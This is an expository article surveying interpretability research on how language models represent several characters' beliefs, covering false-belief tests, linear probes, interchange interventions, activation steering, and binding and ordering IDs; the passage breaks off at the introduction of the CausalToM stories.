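# How language models represent several characters' beliefs and knowledge at once

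## What it means to keep track of what several characters believe

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Much of that text contains people who know different things, such as characters in a novel, parties to a negotiation, or speakers in a chat. To continue it sensibly, a model has to distinguish what is true in the situation from what each person believes. Researchers look inside models for where a character's belief is represented, what ties it to that character rather than another, and which step selects the right view when a question calls for one. The same problem arises when the model speaks as one of the people. A *simulated character* is a speaker or agent whose words and choices the model produces, such as a figure in a story or a persona that a user assigns.

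Anna paints a cup blue, and Ben then repaints it red. Carol sees Anna paint the cup but doesn't see Ben repaint it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) test models on a nearly identical story in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, and have them complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is.

A model that follows the story has to keep several answers separate. The cup is red. Carol wrongly believes that it is blue. Ben knows that it is red because he painted it. Anna's belief depends on whether she stayed to watch, which the story leaves open. If Carol had seen neither painter, she would have no belief about the colour. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) instruct their models to answer "unknown" in such cases.

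Carol's answer is the informative one, because a model can answer correctly about the cup and Ben by repeating the last colour in the text, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Steele and colleagues therefore vary which painter acts first independently of which painter Carol saw, so that repeating the last colour succeeds only about half the time.

A *frame* is the perspective from which a fact is read, either reality or one character's belief. In the story of the cup, the cup is red in the frame of reality and blue in Carol's frame. An *asserted* belief is one that the text states outright ("Carol believes the cup is blue"). A *derived* belief is one that the model must infer from what the character could perceive, as in that story.

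### The false-belief test

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's mental states *theory of mind*, and they have a standard test for it in children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace the method to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced it in 1983. A child watches a protagonist put an object in one place. While the protagonist is away, someone moves the object. The experimenter then asks the child where the protagonist will look for it. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test of 1985, Sally misses the move and Anne knows about it.

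The test works because a child who cannot set aside their own knowledge will wrongly point to where the object really is. The story of the cup has the same structure, with "red" corresponding to the object's true location. But the child has seen the events happen, whereas a model has only a text, which contains both the hidden fact and the statement that Carol missed it.

### What happens inside the model

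Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. After the final layer, it converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. After "Carol thinks the cup is", a model that tracks what Carol believes should give "blue" a higher probability than "red".

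The layers do not replace a token's vector. Each one reads from it and adds something to it, and this running vector is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Prakash and colleagues, for the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The MLP term is what a small network computes from the token's own vector. The Attn term is what *attention* brings in from other positions, and only attention moves information between tokens. Because every contribution is added, a much later layer can still use what an early layer wrote.

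Attention consists of many parallel units called heads. A head computes a *query* vector $\mathbf{q}_t$ at the position that is collecting information and a *key* vector $\mathbf{k}_s$ at each position it might collect from. It scores position $s$ by the dot product $\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_s$ (the sum of the products of matching components), scaled down according to how many components the vectors have. An exponential function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The better the query and key match, the larger the weight and the more information the head copies from that position. Suppose that at the end of "Carol thinks the cup is" some head forms a query that matches the key at "blue". The head then copies the colour forward, and the model answers "blue". The hard part is explaining how the query comes to match "blue" and not "red".

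These models read from left to right, so a token's vector cannot draw on later tokens. In the story of the cup, the sentence about what Carol saw comes after both colours, so the vector at "blue" cannot contain the fact that Carol saw that coat of paint. The model can connect Carol to "blue" only at the sentence about Carol or later.

### Reading the state and changing it

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, unlike its *weights*, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. Research on belief tracking often uses two methods for studying activations.

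A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations. To build one for the cup, a researcher writes many stories of this kind, appends to each a statement such as "The cup is blue", records the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token, and fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w} + b)$$

comes out near 1 when the statement is true and near 0 when it is false. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. "True" needs a frame, however. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who ran early probing experiments on character beliefs, label every statement twice, once from the protagonist's viewpoint and once from that of an all-knowing observer. The set also has to include stories in which Carol sees both painters. If she is always mistaken, then whatever is false in reality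 is true for her, and a probe for Carol's belief would be nothing more than a reality probe with its sign reversed.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a probe may have detected a feature that only correlates with the target property, and that later layers may never use what the probe reads. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a linear probe that finds nothing may only mean that the model holds the information in a form that a linear readout cannot recover. A more flexible probe would avoid this problem, but it could compute a belief that the model had not inferred. Given activations that record who painted what and whom Carol saw, it could combine these facts to get Carol's belief,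 and the researcher would credit the model with the inference.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a model uses a representation. The researcher runs the model on an original text and on a second, counterfactual text, copies some of the activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The choice of the second text largely determines what the test can show. Suppose the original is the story of the cup, where the right answer about Carol is "blue". In the counterfactual story, Anna paints the cup green, Ben repaints it yellow, and Carol sees only Ben paint it, so the right answer is "yellow". The researcher then copies the residual stream at the last token and a chosen layer from the counterfactual run into the original one.

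- If the answer becomes "yellow", the copied vector already contained the colour.
- If the answer becomes "red", the vector contained no colour but something like a reference to the second painter, which the model then looked up in the original story.
- If the answer stays "blue", nothing at that spot and layer was deciding the matter.

"Red" is not the right answer about Carol in either text, so if the model outputs it, that is quite specific evidence about what the vector held. Prakash and colleagues use the term *interchange intervention accuracy* for the share of cases in which the output matches what the hypothesis predicts.

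Often researchers want to swap less than a whole vector. A vector in the residual stream has thousands of components and carries many things at once, and one can replace only the part that lies in a chosen *subspace*, a small set of directions. With $P$ the projection onto that subspace, $\mathbf{h}_o$ the original vector and $\mathbf{h}_c$ the counterfactual one, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = P\,\mathbf{h}_c + (I - P)\,\mathbf{h}_o .$$

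Everything outside the subspace stays the same. The researcher usually finds the subspace by an automatic search for directions that produce the predicted change. This weakens the evidence somewhat because, as Steele and colleagues acknowledge, the search can find a subspace that changes the answer but isn't the mechanism the model normally uses. Controls such as swapping a random subspace of the same size, or deleting the subspace during an ordinary run, help tell these cases apart.

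Probes remain useful even when researchers can run interventions. A swap can show that a vector affects the answer without showing whether the vector carries the belief itself or some intermediate signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) makes this point with experiments on image models that count objects. Both methods need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online interface do not normally give, so researchers can study those models only through their answers.

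### Three ways a model could organise beliefs

At least three internal arrangements would let a model answer every question about the cup correctly, and engineers have built something like each of them by hand.

With *separate stores*, the model keeps one set of facts per character. Carol's set contains a blue cup, while Ben's set and a further set for reality both contain a red cup. Steele and colleagues cite a system by Melanie Sclar and co-workers that maintains an explicit graph of each character's beliefs alongside the language model. According to *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), the role-playing system MENTOR gives each role its own memory.

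The alternative is a *shared record*, a single internal representation of the facts that the model uses for every character it describes or plays. In a *labelled record*, each entry in the shared record is marked with who believes it. For example, "blue cup" might be marked as believed by Carol, and "red cup" as believed by Ben and true. ReverieMem, which Zhang also describes, similarly tags each fact in a novel with the characters who can see it.

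A shared record could also contain only events and who witnessed them, with no beliefs. The model would then compute a *view on demand*. When asked about Carol, it would find what she saw and read off the colour. A method by Alex Wilf and colleagues does something similar explicitly, by rewriting the context from one character's viewpoint before the model answers.

Prakash and colleagues offer a reason to expect that models do something like working out characters' beliefs only when they are needed. A model reading a story can't tell which questions will follow, so working out every character's belief about every object in advance would mostly be wasted effort. Leaving the facts where they are, with enough information to find them again, takes less computation. But this is an argument about efficiency, and a model also has reasons to work out beliefs early, since what Carol does in the next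 sentence may depend on what she thinks.

The arrangements come apart when two characters share a belief. Add Dan, who stood next to Carol and saw exactly what she saw.

| | After the story, before any question | Edit that changes Carol's answer only | Edit that changes Carol's and Dan's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | "Blue" is present twice, once for Carol and once for Dan | Replace the colour in Carol's store | No single edit to one store is enough |
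| Labelled record | "Blue" is present once, with labels for Carol and Dan | Remove Carol's label | Replace the colour in the shared entry |
| View on demand | Both coats of paint and who saw them are present; nobody's belief is | Change what the record has about Carol's seeing, or the lookup at the question | Replace the colour of Anna's coat |

Separate stores are the easiest to tell from the rest, because only with them could a researcher change what Carol thinks about the cup's colour without changing any information Dan's answer depends on or the model's record of Carol's access to the colour. The two kinds of shared record are harder to tell apart, because a label meaning "Carol holds the first colour" differs from a note meaning "Carol saw the first painter" only in whether the model has already inferred her belief from what she saw. If a probe could read Carol's belief before any question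 was asked, that would favour the label, subject to the doubts about probes above.

A model could combine several ways of representing beliefs. It might store a belief when the text states it, but work out an implied belief only when asked about it. Or it might store what is true and record a character's beliefs only where they differ.

### Describing a character and playing one

A model can describe a character's beliefs, for example by answering "What colour does Carol think the cup is?" A user can also tell the model to play Carol and then ask her to fetch the cup. Carol should look for a blue cup. If she asks where the red cup is, the model has let her use information she could not have, which is called a *leak*. Her actions, such as which cupboard she opens, can also leak this information.

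Zhang's experiments compare two runs of the same model. In one, the model speaks as a character. In the other, it states out of character whether that character could hear or understand what someone said. Testing both matters because a model could answer correctly about Carol and still fail to act on that answer when playing her. In games and simulations, the software typically gives the model a record of the whole scene, so the model has more information than the character it plays.

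How a model stores beliefs matters when it plays a character. If it kept separate stores and drew Carol's lines only from hers, it would have no information about the red cup to reveal. With a shared record, "red" is available at every word Carol speaks, and the model has to select her view each time to keep it out. Researchers cannot tell from good behaviour alone which arrangement a model has, because a shared record with reliable selection would produce the same behaviour.

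In the examples so far, every fact was in the prompt, the text that the model receives. A simulated character may also need to be ignorant of things that the model learned in training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the example of Charles Darwin in 1882, who could not have heard of DNA and would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. The prompt doesn't list what Darwin knew, so the model has to judge this from its general knowledge of the period. An engineer can delete the mention of Ben's coat of paint from the prompt before the model speaks as Carol, but can't delete knowledge of DNA from the model's weights each time a user wants to talk to Darwin.

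Sturgeon and colleagues examine this second kind of fact with a *truth probe*, a linear probe that learns to separate true statements from false ones. They use it to test whether a model that affirms the existence of the aether in Darwin's voice also represents that claim internally as true. They use the word "belief" for the model only as shorthand for what such probes and follow-up questions reveal, and they note that the probe may be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Philosophical accounts of role-play differ on whether a model playing Darwin has beliefs of its own.

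## Reading characters' beliefs from a model's activations

The first studies of how models represent characters' beliefs used linear probes. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two small models with about seven billion weights each. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to twelve models and added controls. The accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest, since Mistral answered only 33% of simple false-belief questions correctly on a test where GPT-4 already scored 98%. But the same experimental design can be used on larger models, and the results are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

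### Noor and the milk pitcher

Both studies use stories from BigToM, a dataset that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues made in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in templates. In one story Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two endings, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she doesn't. In every story, a character wants something and observes the state of the world, and then an event changes that state with or without the character noticing.

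Zhu and colleagues add a short statement to the end of each story. They label it true or false twice, once for an all-knowing *oracle* and once for the character, the *protagonist*, which gives four possible combinations.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement after the story | True in reality | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
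| No | The milk pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The milk pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues also treat the oracle's label as the model's own belief. That is a strong interpretation, since the label only marks what is true in the story, and a model could track that without having a belief of its own.

The model reads the story and the statement with no question or instruction attached. The researchers record the output of every attention head at the last token, and for each head they train one logistic probe per label. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss between the labels $y_i$ and the probe's outputs $\hat{y}_i$ over $N$ examples,

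$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\Big],$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. A second kind of probe predicts both labels together, treating the four combinations as four classes:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_m = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x}W_m + \mathbf{b}_m).$$

The matrix $W_m$ has one column of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

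### What the probes found

Many of Mistral's attention heads encode what is true in reality. They sit throughout the network except in the first layers, and the best one averages 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For Noor's view, most heads do no better than guessing, and only a group in the middle layers exceeds 80%. That figure is probably a little high, because it comes from picking the best of many heads on one split of the data. Over the 100 splits, the best head averages 78.3%.

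A probe for Noor's view does not simply detect what is actually true. If it did, it would be right whenever she saw the change and wrong whenever she missed it. But the best head scores 80.7% when the character's belief is true and 76.2% when it is false.

A second explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that a head carries two separate facts (whether the statement is true in reality and whether Noor saw the swap) that the model has never combined. In the table above, a statement is true for Noor if it is true in reality and she saw the swap, or if it is false in reality and she missed it. A linear probe adds up evidence with fixed weights, so from the two separate facts it could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues test their ten best heads against a baseline of exactly 75%. All ten beat it, but their averages lie between 76.5% and 78.3%, so these heads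 seem to carry only slightly more than the two separate facts.

The four-class probe does not resolve this. Its best head identifies the right row 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the probe has a separate set of weights for each row, so it can pick out the row from two separate facts: whether the statement is true in reality and whether Noor saw the swap. If the statement is false and Noor missed the swap, the answer is the last row, even if the model has not worked out what Noor believes. The result does show that some middle-layer heads carry enough information to determine her belief. This would be expected if the model recorded events and witnesses and computed beliefs when needed, but also if it stored her belief.

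Zhu and colleagues also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, and accuracy rose overall. They conclude that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. The networks may also have combined the information themselves, a risk with any flexible probe.

The probe reads the activations at the end of the statement, after the model has processed a specific claim about the milk. Even a perfect probe at that point couldn't show that the model had determined what Noor believes while processing the story.

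### Steering along the belief directions

To test whether these representations affect what the model answers, Zhu and colleagues altered them while the model responded to questions such as "Does Noor believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?" Their method, *inference-time intervention*, selects the heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to each one's output:

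$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big).$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $P_l^h$ maps it into the smaller space in which head $h$ works, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. The added vector points in the direction $\theta_l^h$, and its length is the strength $\alpha$ times $\sigma_l^h$, the amount by which the head's activations normally vary along that direction. Researchers call this kind of edit *steering*.

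They tried four directions: a random one, the protagonist probe's weights, the reverse of the oracle probe's weights, and the four-class probe's weights for "true for the protagonist, false in reality". The scores below are Mistral's share of correct answers on questions about the character's belief.

| Direction added | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions of a story right |
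|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true in reality" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false in reality" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Each question has two options, so 0.33 is well below chance. Unsteered Mistral usually attributed its own information to the character, as young children do in the Sally-Anne test. Steering along random directions had almost no effect, and neither did steering along the protagonist probe's own direction, although it best predicted the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for reality may have overpowered it.

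In Mistral, steering with the four-class direction doubled accuracy on false-belief stories but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.85 on true-belief stories, partly because some answers were in a format that the grading did not accept. The last column, the share of stories with both versions right, matters most, because steering that only made the model favour the outdated state of the world would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief stories. Mistral's share rose from 0.31 to 0.58, so steering did improve its ability to tell the two versions apart. DeepSeek's ability mostly did not improve. Its accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74 on false-belief stories and fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on true-belief stories, but its share with both versions right only moved from 0.37 to 0.38.

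Some of Mistral's gain also has little to do with beliefs. The paper's appendix lists answers that steering corrected, and in at least three cases the unsteered model had written the right belief next to the wrong option letter. In one, it wrote that Juan still believes his tomatoes are ripe, but gave the letter for the option in which he knows they are crushed.

The directions were at least not specific to one set of questions. Zhu and colleagues used directions found with belief questions to steer the models on questions about what the character will do next, and Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. On ToMi, an older benchmark with differently written stories, it rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the steering did not disrupt the model as a whole.

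It is less clear what the direction encodes. By construction, it points towards cases where the statement is false in reality and the character missed the change. Zhu and colleagues also found that the words of a story that most affect the activations along it are those for what the character wants and first does, the event that changes the world, and whether the character perceived that event. Those words are enough to infer the belief, so the steering may have worked by strengthening the model's representation of who saw what.

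### Model size, fine-tuning and prompt wording

Bortoletto and colleagues probed the residual stream instead of individual heads, in two families of models. Llama-2 models have 7, 13 or 70 billion weights. Each size has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version that was also *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on example answers and human ratings. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and include one fine-tuned version.

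In all twelve models, a probe can decode what is true in reality almost from the first layers, and its accuracy quickly approaches 100%. The character's belief only becomes decodable in the middle layers, and probes for it score below chance in the early ones. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to overfitting, where a probe learns accidental patterns in its training examples. They note that Zhu and colleagues' code had replaced all scores below 50% with 50%.

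The reality label may be easier to decode because of how BigToM's statements are worded, rather than because models first establish the facts and then work out perspectives. Even Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, reaches 95% on it. In BigToM, the unexpected event nearly always spoils what the character wanted. For example, tomatoes get crushed, flowers wilt, or a projector loses power. A statement that describes something broken or missing is therefore usually true in reality, and a probe could learn this from the statement's wording without using the story. Probing the statements on their own would show how much of the accuracy comes from this. A probe can't use this shortcut for the character's view, because the same statement is true from Noor's point of view in one version of the story and false in the other.

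Accuracy on the character's view generally grows with model size, but models of similar size can differ. It is about 80% for Llama-2-13B and only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning helps most in small models. The best layer of the Llama-2 chat model beats the best layer of the base model by 20.0 percentage points at 7 billion weights, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. So Mistral's thin margin over 75% is partly specific to that model and perhaps partly a result of probing single heads. The larger Llama-2 models give better evidence that a character's view is available as a linear feature.

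A probe on Llama-2-70B has over 8,000 adjustable weights, enough to fit patterns that have nothing to do with beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- They shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to chance, so the probes could not simply memorise arbitrary labels. (Pythia's accuracy was too low to begin with for this comparison to mean much.)
- They reduced the activations to their *principal components*, the few directions along which they vary most, before training. The probes recovered most of their accuracy from far fewer numbers.

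From this they conclude that the representations are structured and not a product of spurious correlations. The controls support a narrower conclusion, because shuffling the labels destroys every relation between text and label, including the accidental ones. It therefore can't distinguish a representation of Noor's belief from a feature that happens to correlate with it in these stories. One candidate is the phrase "does not see" combined with whichever kind of milk the story mentions first, which would give the right answer throughout BigToM but has nothing to do with Noor in particular.

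In tests of wording, putting ten random tokens in front of the statement lowered the probes' accuracy on the character's view, as did adding an unrelated second statement, such as one about a water valve. Adding "In the end" to clarify which moment the statement refers to was meant to improve accuracy but didn't. In the sample prompt the unrelated statement comes last, so the probe reads a token from the sentence about the valve. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising there, but accuracy on what is true in reality stayed high in all these tests, at around 95% even with the unrelated statement.

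Stating the initial belief outright ("Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk") was the only change that improved accuracy on the character's view. This suggests that the models represent a belief more clearly when the text states it than when they have to infer it from what the character saw.

There is some doubt about what these probes detected. The paper's diagram of the two labels shows the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but its sample prompts put "Noor believes" before it. This wording directs the model to Noor's perspective and makes "true in reality" an odd label for the sentence.

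### A second way of steering

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered their models, with a method called *contrastive activation addition* that requires no probes. For each story $p$ they take a positive completion $c_p$ and a negative one $c_n$, such as two opposing belief statements, and average the difference in the residual stream at layer $l$ over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_p,c_n)\in D}\big[\mathbf{a}_l(p,c_p) - \mathbf{a}_l(p,c_n)\big].$$

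The method adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model answers. This improved results much more than inference-time intervention did. Llama-2-13B-chat originally got both versions of a story right 47% of the time, which rose to 59% with inference-time intervention and 91% with the added vector. On questions that ask for a character's belief given the character's actions, adding the vector raised its score from 31% to 87%.

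They interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But if the positive completions are the ones that fit the story, averaging over many stories would also leave something more general, like the difference between a fitting and an unfitting answer, and such a vector would also improve answers to all three types of question. To check for side effects, they ran a control in which the event changes nothing that matters to the character. The control scores exactly match the scores on true-belief stories in all twelve models, with and without steering, so they are hard to count as separate evidence.

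The results for the weakest models are even less informative. Llama-2-7B and three Pythia models score exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, for all three types of question. Their answers seem not to depend on the story, as would happen if they always chose the same option letter. Steering moves many of these scores to exactly 54%, probably because the model switches to a different fixed answer. The results for Llama-2-13B-chat don't have this problem and are the paper's best evidence that editing activations can improve how a model tracks beliefs.

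### Beliefs in video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, moved the experiment to multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with accompanying text. Two agents move around a small grid with three rooms, where closed doors block their view. The grid makes it clear exactly what each agent perceived. In real footage, they point out, it is often unclear whether a person noticed a plate on the table.

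Li and colleagues probed the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL at the last token. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers through to the last could separate correct from incorrect beliefs from an agent's perspective, but heads in the early layers could not. The character's view appears at a similar depth in text models, though in Mistral only a small group of heads carried it. Li and colleagues think the grid world's simplified information makes it easy for the beliefs to reach the last layers.

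The labels may also have made the task easier. A "true" example needs both the right perspective and the right inference about the belief, while a "false" example can be wrong about either. A head that only registered whether the perspective was right could therefore score well without representing any belief. The text also gives information about each agent's perspective, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model worked out from the images what the closed door was hiding.

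### What a probe would have to show

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when it is reasonable to call something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the criteria for a model's own beliefs about the world, but they also work for a character's beliefs if one replaces "true" with "what the character should believe".

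*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly correct on questions one would expect the model to get right, because a belief should help explain why the model performs well. However, other properties can coincide with truth across a whole dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which reached high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had seen some other negations in training.

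A probe that seems to read a character's belief from a story may instead be reading how likely a statement is to come next in the text. Suppose that a text mentions that Noor does not see the swap and then continues with the word "Belief:". The likely next words are "oat milk", which is also what Noor believes. Because the model was trained to predict text, its activations probably reflect how expected a statement is, and a probe could score well on Noor's beliefs by reading this expectation. Telling the two apart would require stories in which the likely continuation is not what the character believes, for example because the narrator is ironic or because similar stories usually end the other way.

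*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be logically consistent, to survive rephrasing, and to extend to combinations of sentences. If a probe reads a belief that the pitcher contains oat milk, it should also read disbelief in "the pitcher does not contain oat milk". The character probes' drop in accuracy after ten random tokens counts against them, since the tokens did not change the statement's meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that coherence alone is too weak a test, because a probe that tracked "true in some imagined world" or "believed by most Westerners" would pass as easily as one that tracked "true". This weakness is useful for stories, because a model that tracks several characters needs one such structure per frame, each internally consistent but free to contradict the others.

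*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a model represented truth along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, a researcher would need to know the subject before reading the belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two different methods. There is fairly good evidence of uniformity in Mistral, where the heads that were accurate on BigToM also tended to be accurate on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86.

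Representing characters' beliefs also calls for uniformity across the people in a single story, but the probes so far have each covered only one protagonist. In Noor's story the coworker has beliefs too, and they match reality because the coworker made the swap. A probe for "the protagonist" can't show whether the model stores Noor's beliefs and the coworker's separately or keeps one record that it reads differently depending on whom the text is about. This is the largest gap in the probing work on that question. Training a probe on one of two characters who hold different false beliefs in the same story, then testing it on the other, would begin to close the gap.

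*Use* requires the representation to guide what the model does. In steering experiments, edits along some of the directions change answers in the expected way, but this doesn't show that the model relies on those directions when nobody is editing it. An added vector can push activations into a state that no text would produce, and the model may respond to that even if the direction plays no part in how it normally answers. Interchange interventions are a cleaner test because they insert only activations that the model itself computed. Prakash and colleagues use them and find that the model's answer depends on *lookbacks*, steps in which the model retrieves, at a later token, information it stored at an earlier one.

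## How a model ties a fact to the character who knows it

A lookback can fetch the right fact only if the model has already linked that fact to something the question mentions. If a story says that Carla pours coffee and Bob pours beer, the model can still access all four words when it reaches the question, but it also needs some record of which drink goes with which person. Researchers call this link *binding* and first studied it in texts that don't involve beliefs.

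### Binding IDs

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If a user asks which city Bob lives in, a model should answer "Bangkok". The model's weights store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but not the link between Bob and Thailand, which exists only in this text. The model has to represent that link in its activations. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how it does so.

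They propose that the model creates an abstract marker for each pair, a *binding ID*, and attaches it to both members. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches his. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ with ID $k$, the activations at their tokens are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

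In each sum, the first vector represents the person or country and the second represents the ID. The activations at "Bob" are $f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1)$, and those at "Thailand" are $f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ need not be equal, as long as a later layer can match them.

If this formula is right, a researcher can change which country goes with Bob without changing either word. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries cancel out, leaving $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps their IDs. They did the same for the two people, then checked how often LLaMA-30B's answers still agreed with the text.

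| IDs that the researchers swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of IDs made the model give each person the other's city. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, which is hard to explain unless the model compares the person's ID with the city's. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also edited the model's encoding of token position so that the two people traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the ID isn't simply a record of a word's position.

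Binding IDs also carry over between tasks, at least partly. In a capitals task, with texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for IDs from the capitals task itself and 31% for random vectors. IDs from a task with answers several tokens long gave only 47%. All the sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models they tested use binding IDs, and the interventions work better in larger models. However, they also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different binding mechanism.

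### Ordering IDs

The formula doesn't specify what makes ID 0 different from ID 1. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the difference is mostly the order in which things are mentioned. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on. Each text ends with a prompt such as "Box Z contains the". An *ordering ID* is the model's internal code for a box's position among the boxes mentioned, or an object's position among the objects.

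Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box's letter in the final prompt and computed their principal components. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes line up along the first component in the order in which the text mentions them. The researchers then moved the activation at "Z" along this direction,

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha B^{\top}(B\mathbf{x} + \beta \mathbf{v}),$$

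where $B$ projects onto the leading components, $\mathbf{v}$ is one step along the ordering direction, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the edit. With no edit the model says that Box Z contains the coffee. With one step it says the stone, and with two steps the map. Three steps give the map again, and four give the string, so the model skips the coat, which was fourth in the list. Dai and colleagues explain this by saying that each ordering ID covers a range along the direction, so that one step can stay inside a range or jump over one.

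They checked that the direction encodes order rather than token position by adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the text. The filler shifts every later word without changing the order. Activations along the direction were highly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that nothing was in any box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E..."). The apple and Box E still got matching ordering IDs, with a correlation only slightly lower than before. So matching ordering IDs alone do not mean that two things belong together, and the model has to do something more with these IDs to use order for binding. The researchers acknowledge that they did not find which part of the network does this, and that they looked only at activations in the final prompt, not in the text before it.

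### The CausalToM stories

Prakash and colleagues traced how a model uses ordering IDs to answer questions about beliefs. BigToM, the dataset used in the early probing studies, did not suit their method, because an interchange intervention needs pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. Their example is a BigToM story in which someone opens a gate to release floodwater. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

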